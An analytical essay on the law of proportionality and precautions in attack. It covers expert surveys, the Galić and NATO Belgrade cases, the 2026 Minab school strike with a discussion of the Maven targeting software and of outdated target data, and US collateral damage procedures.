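EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the rule covers only incidental harm, meaning harm that civilians suffer during an attack on a military objective. The attacker must also weigh that harm against the military advantage for each specific attack, although lawyers do not agree on what an attack is.

The treaty lists death, injury and damage to civilian objects, but whether other kinds of harm count is disputed. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting of about twenty experts that the Red Cross and Université Laval held in Quebec. Its agenda included illness, mental harm, economic loss, displacement and "reverberating" effects, which reach civilians only later. If bombing a transformer station cuts power to both a radar and a water pump, the attacker has to decide whether to count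 deaths from dirty water the following month.

Provost and Wijenayake, two legal scholars at McGill University, argue that harm to a child must weigh more than the same harm to an adult, since IHL already gives children special protection. On this view, the number of civilians killed is not enough to measure the harm.

The total also depends on how the attacker counts people whose status is unclear. An article in Just Security covers the case where attackers have verified that a building is a lawful target but remain in serious doubt about the people near it. Suppose there are ten of them, each as likely to be a fighter as a civilian, and that more than seven civilian deaths would be excessive. Averaging gives five expected civilian deaths and permits the attack, while presuming that all ten are civilians forbids it. According to the article, a commander who tries and fails to verify that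 an attack meets the proportionality rule must not attack, because allowing the attack would reward not finding out. This fits the doubt rule better than averaging does, since it would be odd to presume that a person is a civilian when deciding whether to target them but count them as half a civilian when they are near another target.

### What counts as advantage

Gisel's report describes a narrow and a wide view of military advantage. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits military advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening the enemy's forces. A manual on air and missile warfare from a Harvard research programme includes anything that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's. Legal writers generally exclude purely political, economic or psychological gains, such as frightening the public. One leading textbook excludes even forcing the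 enemy to negotiate.

The words "concrete and direct" further limit what counts as military advantage. According to the 1987 commentary, the advantage should be "substantial and relatively close". It should probably also reflect the chance of success. Prosecutors in the trial of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, argued that a target's value should be considered relative to the likelihood of destroying or neutralizing it. On that view, a strike with a one-in-four chance of destroying a radar counts for only a quarter of the radar's value, though the bomb may be just as dangerous to nearby civilians whether it hits or misses.

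Ten states, including Australia, Britain and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than part by part. The usual example is from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges, airfields and fuel dumps around the Pas de Calais, chiefly to convince the Germans that the invasion would land there and not in Normandy. A single raid achieved little by itself but a good deal as part of the deception. Some writers extend the "whole" to the entire military campaign, while others confine it to an operation with defined limits. The narrower reading seems right, because almost any raid contributes something to winning a war, so under the broader reading the requirement that the advantage be "concrete and direct" would exclude very little.

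### A football match and a television station

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) examined these elements in the trial of Stanislav Galić, the general whose Bosnian Serb corps besieged Sarajevo. Its judgment, *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), bases the test on what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. This is close to the reasonable commander standard, and the legal journal JUSTICE (2026) calls the test "conduct-oriented, not result-oriented".

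On 1 June 1993, residents of the Sarajevo district of Dobrinja held a football tournament in a parking lot. They chose it because apartment blocks on three sides and a hill on the fourth hid it from the Serb lines. About 200 people were watching when two shells exploded, killing more than ten and injuring about 100. The majority of the judges found no evidence that the gunners knew of the match, and classed the shelling as indiscriminate fire on a civilian area. They added that the attack would have been unlawful even if the gunners had known of the match and aimed at the Bosnian soldiers in the crowd. The judges called the number of soldiers "significant", but held that anyone would have expected shelling a crowd of that size, with numerous children in it, to cause excessive harm.

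The judges did not say how much military advantage killing the soldiers would have brought. At a later trial, according to Detektor's *Mladic Witness Denies Serb Mortar Attacks* (2015), lawyers for Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, read out a Bosnian Army intelligence document that counted seven of the dead and fifty of the injured as soldiers. If the document is accurate, the shells hit roughly one civilian for every soldier. That ratio is lower than the one Conricus praised, yet the judges considered the attack clearly excessive.

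The second case concerns the central studio of Serbian state television in Belgrade, which NATO bombed on 23 April 1999, killing between 10 and 17 people. In 2000, a committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the ICTY prosecutor accepted NATO's argument that the studio was part of the Yugoslav military's communications network. It doubted NATO's other argument, that the station's propaganda justified the attack, because weakening support for a government is unlikely to be a concrete and direct military advantage. Assuming that the studio was a lawful target, the committee found the death toll "unfortunately high" but not "clearly disproportionate".

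The committee did not estimate the military advantage gained from the strike. NATO had described the network as hardened and redundant, with more than 100 radio relay sites, so losing one building might have made little difference. But NATO also hit relay towers and power transformers that night. The committee's finding is easier to defend if the deaths at the studio are weighed against the advantage from all these strikes together than if they are weighed against the advantage from the studio strike alone.

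The committee offered two easy cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and it need not spare an ammunition dump because a farmer is ploughing nearby. For cases between these extremes, the committee left open how much weight to give military advantage and civilian harm, what to count as either, over what period and area to measure them, and how much danger a commander must expose troops to to spare civilians. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same values. It left the judgment to the "reasonable military commander" and expected such commanders to agree in many cases, though not in close ones.

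Additional Protocol I forbids attacks expected to cause "excessive" civilian harm, but the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes an attack a war crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. A commander can therefore break the Protocol's rule without committing the crime, so a finding that an attack was not clearly disproportionate does not settle whether it was lawful.

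### The test as an inequality

The structure of the test is easier to see in symbols. Let *H* be the expected civilian harm, *A* the anticipated military advantage and *k* the exchange rate between them, meaning how much harm the law tolerates for each unit of advantage. An attack passes if

*H* ≤ *k* · *A*

Wood's figure of twenty deaths is a value for *k* · *A*, so we can't tell from it how much is due to the importance of the command centre and how much to the exchange rate.

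*H* is the easiest part to estimate because deaths can be counted. If a family of five has a 30% chance of being at home, and a strike would kill them all, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Someone still has to choose the weights for injuries, ruined houses and children.

*A* has no unit. Suppose a targeting staff scores the command centre at 8 out of 10 and a radio mast at 2. If up to twenty civilian deaths are acceptable for the command centre, *k* is 20 / 8 = 2.5, and attacking the mast would justify up to five. A second staff ranks the two targets in the same order but scores the mast at 4. With the same *k*, attacking the mast would now justify up to ten deaths. Neither staff has made a mistake, because they agreed only on which target mattered more, and a ranking does not determine how far apart the scores should be. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the number of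 acceptable deaths, since *k* would shrink to a tenth, but stretching only part of the scale would.

Even with an agreed unit for military advantage, such as hours of delay to an enemy brigade, the second gap would remain because the law sets no value for *k*. Unless someone fixes *k* beforehand, the inequality cannot rule out any attack that offers some military advantage, because a large enough *k* would let it pass.

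Both quantities also shift with context. If ten bridges cross a river and the enemy needs only one of them, the army is stopped only when all ten are destroyed, so the first nine strikes gain almost nothing on their own. Judged one at a time, those strikes could justify hardly any civilian deaths, while a single plan to destroy all ten could justify many. JURIST reports that some Israeli officials argued that IHL permits higher civilian casualties when the survival of the state is at stake, which would raise the exchange rate, *k*, for the whole war. Gisel's report cites the opposing view, that the larger political context of a war has no place in the assessment. This view is more convincing, because most governments at war, on either side, can persuade themselves that their survival is in danger.

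A defender of the formula can reply that people who decide on attacks must be using some *k*, whether they admit it or not. There is something to this. If an officer approves a strike on a fuel depot with five expected deaths, and refuses one on an identical depot with twelve, then

5 ≤ *k* · *A* < 12

and the officer's limit lies somewhere in that range, even if the officer never thought of a number. But it doesn't follow that a single rate lies behind all of an officer's decisions. The same officer may approve twelve deaths a week later, after losing a friend, and then no constant fits. Nor can anyone carry the result from fuel depots to radio masts without first comparing their value, which brings back the missing unit. The implied rate is therefore a check on consistency between similar cases. That is worth having, since an army that kept records of expected harm could find out whether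 two of its officers were applying very different limits.

### What experts do with the test

If there is a shared exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage, people who know or apply the law should give similar answers. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable Protection* by surveying 289 academics from 11 countries who specialize in the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American citizens. All of them were asked how much incidental harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios.

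The researchers considered expert judgments reliable if they converged on similar answers, responded to the relevant factors, and resisted bias. Academics and officers responded well to the relevant factors and understood the principle in the abstract, which the ordinary citizens did not. But neither group reached what the study calls "reasonable judgment convergence". Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said of the missing coefficient in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the team had hoped experts "would help us to arrive at this value, but they couldn't".

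Experts who change their answers in the right direction when the facts change are not guessing. They agree on what matters but disagree on how much civilian harm is too much. That disagreement is decisive for a civilian near a target. If one legal adviser would accept five deaths and another forty, an attack expected to kill twenty would be judged lawful or unlawful depending on who is on duty. Without an agreed answer, there is also no standard for grading the judgments of a student, a staff officer or a language model.

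If two officers give different numbers of acceptable civilian deaths, one may put a lower value on civilian lives or may think the target matters more to the battle, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. The level of agreement among Americans also differed widely from that among non-Americans, in both the academic and the military groups. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Daniel Statman, who helped to draft the Israeli army's ethical code, presented this as a comparison with Israeli officers' "international counterparts", but the survey covered the officers of only one other country. Answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence of how an army behaves in a war.

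*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports an earlier experiment that identifies one source of disagreement. In the summer of 2013, researchers questioned 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them practising lawyers and half law graduates studying for a master's degree. Each read one of sixteen versions of a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza, which combined four descriptions of the goal with four levels of risk to people's rights. The table gives the effect of each step on the probability that a respondent would call the plan proportional.

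| Change in the plan | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The aim is to prevent an attack, not to punish one | +20.0 |
| The attack to be prevented is likely to be severe | −1.2 (not significant) |
| The targets are senior figures | +7.6 (not significant) |
| Capturing the suspects is not feasible | +13.6 (marginally significant) |
| The car is outside the urban area | +23.7 |
| The suspects are on a motorcycle, not in a car | +1.9 (not significant) |

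The lawyers' politics mattered at least as much as any of these facts. Hawks had a 90.9% probability of judging an average plan "proportional", compared with 78.1% for centrists and 52.1% for doves. Yet the facts affected the verdicts of hawks and doves by similar amounts, and the researchers found no sign that either group processed the information in a biased way.

The inequality helps to interpret this result. For positive quantities, taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging turns it into

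log *k* + log *A* − log *H* ≥ 0

so the goal, the risk and the exchange rate each add or subtract something separately. The lawyers' answers had roughly that form. The facts changed *A* and *H* for everyone in much the same way, while politics acted like a different starting value of *k*. The resemblance is loose, because the plans did not specify numbers of expected deaths, and a killing meant purely as punishment arguably has no military advantage at all. It does suggest that better intelligence would not bring the two groups together, since they were not disagreeing about the facts.

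Telling the lawyers that the attack to be prevented was likely to be severe made almost no difference, although under the law severity should be central to the value of preventing it. The researchers suggest that the wording or the sample size may explain this. They also note that the study covered one policy in one country, and they suspect that in real decisions the facts would matter more and politics less. Because they could assign plans at random but not political views, the link with politics is a correlation, though a strong one.

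*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up to the 2020 survey, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a good person's character rather than rules or results. This might help an army decide whom to promote, but it offers less to a court or to the family of someone killed in an attack, because two conscientious commanders can still have very different limits on civilian harm.

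### Fixing a number

The disagreement among experts seems to be a reason to set a fixed limit on civilian deaths, but a fixed limit can also permit more deaths than some officers would accept. Suppose five officers would accept at most 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 civilian deaths for the same target. If their army sets a limit of 10 for all five, civilians get the same protection whoever is on duty, and no officer can accept 50 deaths. But the two most cautious officers now have a higher limit than they would have chosen. Whether civilians are safer overall depends on where the army sets the limit and which officers make most of the decisions.

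A better version lets each officer set a limit by their own judgment, up to a maximum of 10, so the limits become 2, 5, 10, 10 and 10. Protection is still uneven, but no civilian is worse off than before, provided that the cautious officers don't start treating the maximum as the number they are allowed. Casualty cut-off values are a milder form of this, in which an attack with expected casualties above the cut-off is referred to a more senior commander.

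A single number for every target also ignores military advantage, which is half of the test. A limit of ten civilian deaths would allow an attack that killed ten civilians and one sentry, but forbid one that killed eleven civilians and destroyed a missile launcher about to fire on a city. A fixed ratio of civilians to fighters is no better. If the figures in the Bosnian Army document were accurate, a limit of two civilians per fighter would have allowed Galić's gunners to shell the football match. An army could instead set a separate limit for each type of target, which would take some account of military advantage. The experts who wrote the list would disagree just as those in the survey did, but they would have to settle the limits once, before the fighting, in a document that others could criticize.

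People can also end up using a number in place of the legal judgment it was meant to support. In the Galić trial, a Serb battalion commander testified that a civilian had to be 300 metres from the front line in order not to be shot at. The judges found this alarming, since it is almost impossible to ensure that civilians stay that far away in a city under siege. The figure concerned distinction, not proportionality, but it shows how badly a measurement can go wrong when it replaces legal judgment, because being near the front line does not make a civilian a fighter.

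The opposite conclusion is that no one should put numbers on a moral judgment, because they make it look more precise than it is. An estimate of nine deaths may be the middle of a range from three to twenty-five, and a program that judged proportionality by a limit of ten could approve the attack without showing that range. This danger is real, but the decision is just as definite without numbers, because the army either drops the bomb or does not. A commander who writes only that the harm was "not excessive" has also applied a limit, but nobody else can tell what it was. The objection is stronger against using a number as the final answer than against writing down an estimate, with its range, so that others can check it.

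### Judging the process

Amichai Cohen interprets the 2020 survey differently. He argues in the Israel Democracy Institute's article that because experts cannot agree on how many deaths are excessive, applying the principle should focus on the process before the decision to attack and on how the army investigates harm to civilians afterwards. An investigator does not need to know how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies to establish whether anyone estimated the harm, looked for a less dangerous method or asked a lawyer. The proposal also relies on recognizing the factors that matter, which the experts did well.

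The 2016 experiment gives some reason for caution, since it suggests that a longer procedure can make an army stricter without making its officers agree. Besides giving an overall verdict, the Israeli lawyers answered four questions in order: whether the goal was worthy, whether the plan would achieve it, whether it did so with the least infringement of rights, and whether the gain justified the remaining harm. Israel's Supreme Court had required a staged analysis of this kind for targeted killings in 2006. The approval rate was about 76% on the last question alone, but roughly half when a plan had to pass all four stages, since each added question was another chance to say no. The longer test did not make the lawyers' verdicts more responsive to the facts or reduce the effect of their politics.

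Judging an attack by the process behind it has a further weakness as a legal standard. The Protocol forbids attacks that are expected to do excessive harm, even if a staff has planned them with great care. If courts examined only the procedure, an army could learn to produce complete files for attacks that it should never have launched. Cohen's approach is most useful in close cases, where the ICTY committee also expected reasonable commanders to disagree. Clear cases still require a limit on the expected harm itself. A court would not need a formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage to find that a commander who bombed a camp full of civilians had broken the law, even if he had documented every step.

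## The duty to check a target and to stop an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out what an attacker must do before and during an attack, so an inquiry into the process behind an attack would start there. A military staff can show from its files that it took each step, even if the steps were inadequate. Many people died at an Iranian school in February 2026 because the steps taken were not enough.

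### The duties one by one

The article opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. This duty covers all military operations, not only attacks, so a commander who routes a tank column around a crowded market is exercising constant care. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the school strike, treats constant care as the principle behind the article's more specific duties. On this reading, it applies throughout planning and execution, not only when someone approves the attack.

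To verify a target, planners have to establish that it is a military objective, that it has no special protection of the kind hospitals have, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack. The article requires a positive finding that the target is military, so finding no sign of civilians is not enough.

The duty to choose weapons and methods carefully applies even when the expected harm would be proportionate. If bombing a workshop would kill five neighbours, and five deaths would not be excessive, the planner must still look for a feasible way to kill fewer. That could mean a smaller bomb, a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, or an attack at night, when the street is empty. An army that can stop rail traffic equally well by attacking a station in a town or by cutting the line in open country must cut the line.

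Leaflets that send residents down a road under shellfire would not count as an effective warning. The exception to the duty to warn usually applies when the attack depends on surprise.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful applies to more people than the other duties. The article assigns verification and the choice of weapons to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but its clause on cancellation names nobody. Lawyers generally read that clause as binding everyone with the power to stop the attack, including a pilot who sees children at the target.

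### What is feasible, and for how long

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" meant "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The law therefore requires more checking from an attacker with more time and better equipment. An air force with daily satellite images has to check its targets more thoroughly than a militia with binoculars does, and it has to check a barracks it has watched for years more thoroughly than a mortar that is firing at its troops.

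The facts can also change after an officer has approved an attack. A van full of families may pull up outside an arms depot while the missile is in the air. The weapon determines how long the attacker can still respond. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but a Tomahawk cruise missile can fly for more than an hour, and operators can redirect recent versions in flight. If an attack uses several missiles, the attacker can check the target again between them.

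Read literally, the clause on cancellation requires an army to cancel an attack only once the mistake "becomes apparent". An army could therefore avoid the duty by arranging for nobody to watch the target. The duty of constant care closes this loophole, since it is hard to describe a choice not to look as constant care.

### What a checklist can establish

A checklist stops a tired officer from forgetting a step, and it tells an investigator who signed for what. It is much weaker evidence that the step was adequate:

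| Duty | What a completed checklist can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | An officer reviewed the target file on a given date | Whether the file still matched the building |
| Choice of means | The planner compared several weapons | Whether another hour of the day would have spared more people |
| Warning | An aircraft dropped leaflets the day before | Whether residents could read them and had somewhere to go |
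| Cancellation | The crew had a way to abort | Whether anyone was looking for a reason to |

Verification matters most, because the other duties depend on its result. A planner who believes that a building is an empty military store will expect no civilian harm, find the attack proportionate, see no reason to wait for night and warn nobody. If the building is actually full of civilians, the attack can kill them even though each of these decisions was correct given what the planner believed.

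### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The school shared a block with a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

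Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Just Security counts three on the school compound. In findings published in September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school was hit twice, a short time apart. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article from the activist outlet YAC News that quotes the mission at length, lists seven detonation points across the school and the base. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the military compound.

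The published death tolls run from 156 to 182. Part of the confusion is that different sources use the number 168 for different groups. In March, Iranian officials quoted by Reuters (2026) said 168 children had been killed. The UN human rights chief, Türk (2026), in *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk*, used the number for pupils, teachers and other victims together. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Iranian state media put the total killed at 168, and that no final count exists. Zachary Cohen of CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Amnesty, which gathered its own evidence, counted 156 dead, more than 120 of them children. The UN mission's figure is at least 156.

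The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late September 2026. Anyone can inspect satellite images, videos and missile fragments, but most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously, many of them about preliminary findings.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls painted blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

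The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets for the US military, still labelled the building a military target. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Those officers are responsible for checking what an intelligence agency sends them. If the data is old, they are expected to look at newer imagery. In March the investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

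Other anonymous accounts differ on what the planners thought the building was. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was on the list as a factory. A second mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or the planners had mistaken the school for it. The UN mission rejected the possibility of a miss, concluding that the school building was the intended point of impact.

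The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that at least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In a July letter to the defence secretary, US senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

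The imagery behind the strike was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Someone also needed to look at the picture and question its label, as the analyst apparently did that same year.

*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports a different warning, described by CNN's sources. They said senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two sources told Zachary Cohen that commanders ignored such warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. This is compatible with the Los Angeles Times account, since the analyst's note concerned one building and the messages concerned the age of the intelligence in general. But the Los Angeles Times account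 points to a record-keeping failure, because the note was in an unconnected tool, while CNN's points to a decision to go ahead despite warnings.

### Could anyone have checked in time?

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. This may seem to show that checking was not feasible. The New York Times also notes that information sometimes goes unverified in a fast-moving situation such as the opening days of a war.

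The excuse is weak for this target because the building could not move and the United States and Israel chose the day the campaign began. Article 57 also applies to each attack separately. A staff with time to verify only 300 of 1,000 targets can attack those 300 first and check the rest while the campaign continues. Just Security argues that a strike based on data so many years out of date is hard to reconcile with a duty to do "everything feasible". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

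Some invented figures give an idea of the risk in an old list. Suppose that each year 1% of the military buildings on a list pass into civilian use. The share of entries that are still correct after *t* years is

0.99^*t*

About 10 entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong after one year, and about 96 after ten. Reviewing the list again doesn't help if the reviewers consult only the same records. If analysts compare each entry with a current image and catch nine in ten of the changes, about 10 wrong entries remain. At an hour per building, checking the whole list would take 25 analysts one 40-hour week. The real rates and times could be very different, and many disused bases stand empty instead of becoming schools. Still, the New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military commands, so a job of roughly this size would have been possible.

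The interval between the missiles was another chance to check the target or stop the attack. Just Security asks whether anyone knew the result of the first strike before releasing the next. If the planners had programmed all the missiles in advance and nobody reassessed the target, that would raise a separate problem under the duty of constant care. If someone was watching and the missiles could accept new instructions, the duty to cancel may have applied too.

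### People or software

The US military plans strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says the system condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Maven includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times describes a more limited role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

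Investigators considered whether AI had caused the mistake. Officials told the New York Times that this was unlikely and that the strike was probably the result of a human error common in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Semafor added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

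An earlier case supports them. In 1999, before any such software existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA, using outdated maps, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff were spread thin. In both cases an intelligence agency mislabeled the target and the military did not check the label.

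Just Security allows that software may have contributed. If Maven took in the old label without any check, it did not create the error, but it may have made the target seem more carefully analyzed than it was. An officer affected by automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer's output too readily, would be less likely to question it. Speed could also matter. When planning takes minutes and checking a building takes an hour, checking holds up the attack, and commanders in a hurry will be tempted to cut it. Nobody has published evidence that either happened in Minab. The known facts support the officials' view that people were at fault, though part of that fault may lie in how they used a fast system with records that were slow to be updated.

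Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the programme that produced Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

### Violation or war crime

Legal analysts largely agree that the strike broke the laws of war. Just Security finds that it violated both the principle of distinction, because the school was in fact a civilian object, and the duty to verify targets. The United States accepts a good-faith belief that a target is lawful as a defence to the distinction violation, but only if the belief is reasonable. A commander who could easily have checked the target will struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

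They disagree about whether it was also a war crime. According to Just Security, the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough. Nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. A court-martial for dereliction of duty would be more realistic, since prosecutors would need to prove only that a service member knew or should have known of a duty and failed to perform it, through negligence or worse. They would still have to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when several agencies handled the file.

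The UN mission reached the opposite conclusion on the war crime. It interviewed 73 people for its wider report on Iran and studied satellite images, videos and munitions, and it found no evidence of military use of the school. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes its finding that the United States struck the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Protocol's definition of indiscriminate attacks includes those not directed at a specific military objective, so it can cover a precise missile that hits its intended target.

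Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a guilty state of mind. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that the United States acted "wilfully", in a sense that includes recklessness. The judges in the Galić case read the word the same way. Lawfare similarly argues that individuals who acted recklessly enough may be guilty of a war crime. It also counts maintaining no-strike lists among the necessary precautions.

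The remaining question is how much the commanders knew. Just Security expressed doubts about command responsibility on the assumption that nobody had specifically warned the commanders of the wrong label. CNN's sources describe only a general warning, so the legal question is whether knowing that a list is old amounts to knowing of a substantial risk to each building on it. In the invented list, a ten-year-old entry has about a 10% chance of being wrong. Any one entry is therefore probably right, but an officer who attacks all 1,000 buildings without checking can be practically certain of hitting some civilian ones. If CNN's account is right, the commanders' conduct seems reckless, because they could have removed most of the risk just by looking at a recent photograph. But that account depends on anonymous sources. The mission's own account of the cause also relied partly on civil society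 organizations, which agreed that outdated intelligence and other failures of verification were the most likely explanation.

The mission's findings do not bind any court. AP reports that the White House dismissed the report and accused only Iran of war crimes, while the State Department gave the findings no credibility.

### Treating a record as a fact

Article 57 requires verification of the target itself. An officer who opens a target file, finds the entry "military" and ticks a box has completed the verification step, but has checked only what an agency once wrote about the building, which was true at the time. In Minab, each further review of the unchanged entry made the file look better supported but added no information about the school.

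The legal check had the same weakness. Under American doctrine, a military lawyer reviews targets at each level of command. But a lawyer whose file describes a building as naval will ask whether a naval building is a lawful target, and the answer is yes. Just Security therefore attributes the failure more to the system than to any single reviewer.

A different fixed rule might have stopped the strike. It could forbid attacking a building until an analyst has examined an image less than 30 days old, searched public maps for the address and recorded the building's current use. The sports field, brightly painted walls and years of material online would have given an ordinary analyst good reason to stop. The check would be required for every target, so an officer with hundreds to prepare couldn't skip it because this one seemed obvious.

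Defenders of flexible standards can rightly reply that "everything feasible" already required all of this, but the standard let people in a rush to supply targets decide what was feasible. The existing procedures also left them room, because American doctrine required current data but made the separate process for vetting the intelligence behind a target optional, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is still unclear whether commanders used it. If CNN's sources are right, the strike resulted both from a literal reading of a label and from commanders' freedom to bypass a warning about it.

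The 30-day rule would work badly for other targets. A truck that launches missiles can leave within minutes, so a month-old image doesn't help locate it. A commander who had to complete the full check before firing might let the truck escape and fail to save the people its missiles were about to hit. An inflexible check is therefore easiest to justify for fixed buildings that pose no immediate threat, where waiting does little harm. Even there, an analyst could tick the boxes after a glance at the picture. Requiring a written description of the building's current use makes that harder, because the analyst has to look at the building to write it.

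### What Central Command changed

Central Command has since turned to AI for some of this checking. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

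These changes address the right problem, because people under pressure skip the tedious work of comparing thousands of old entries with new images and public maps, and a program can do it for every target. If the program misses a discrepancy, though, an analyst who sees no alert may assume the building has been verified. An alert helps only if someone has to resolve it before the launch. CNN's sources say commanders had warnings before Minab and went ahead.

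The military has been slow to study its mistake. The DIA would normally review all the intelligence in detail after such a strike, but nobody had ordered that review by early July, according to Zachary Cohen's sources. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could help commanders who were still attacking Iran. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the usual review, and that its findings, submitted in April, needed more work because the failures went back years. Knowing what went wrong would help officers planning new attacks, since other entries in the same database could be wrong in the same way.

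Pentagon officials stress that commanders still decide whether to strike and that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, the entry will stay wrong until someone corrects it. Nobody made that correction after the analyst's note in 2019.

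## How armies turn the law into procedures and numbers

Before a planned attack, US military staff work through a written procedure that covers distinction, proportionality and precautions. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A classified version has since replaced it, so current practice may differ in detail. For the most difficult targets, the procedure ends with an estimate of civilian casualties. For years, staff then compared that estimate with a cut-off value to determine who could approve the attack.

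### From target list to approval

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner 2024) summarizes the six phases of targeting in American and NATO doctrine. The commander sets objectives, and the staff develop, vet and rank a list of targets. They match weapons to the targets. The commander then decides and assigns forces, which plan and carry out the attack. Afterwards the staff assess whether it worked. A "planned" attack is on a target known in advance, such as a bunker. A "dynamic" attack is on one that turns up unexpectedly, such as a truck carrying rockets, and leaves much less time for each phase. The United States defines "target" more narrowly than NATO does, and has reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

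Rules of engagement are orders that tell troops when and how they may use force in a particular operation. They can be stricter than the law, for instance by forbidding air strikes on houses that troops could lawfully attack, but they cannot permit what the law forbids.

Nobody may attack without positive identification of the target. An earlier version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), defined this as "reasonable certainty" that the object is a legitimate military target. The 2015 definition lists ways of identifying a target, such as visual recognition and electronic signals, and no longer mentions a degree of certainty. Both versions note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The analyst who estimates the damage only confirms that someone else has identified the target,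 so the detailed calculation starts after the step where the error behind most of these incidents occurs.

The no-strike list identifies protected places by name and coordinates. Regional commands compile it from reports by intelligence agencies, diplomats, allies and others. The most sensitive places, including cemeteries, are in Category I, while power lines and large canals are in Category II. A separate list covers restricted targets, which are lawful military targets that troops may attack only in certain ways.

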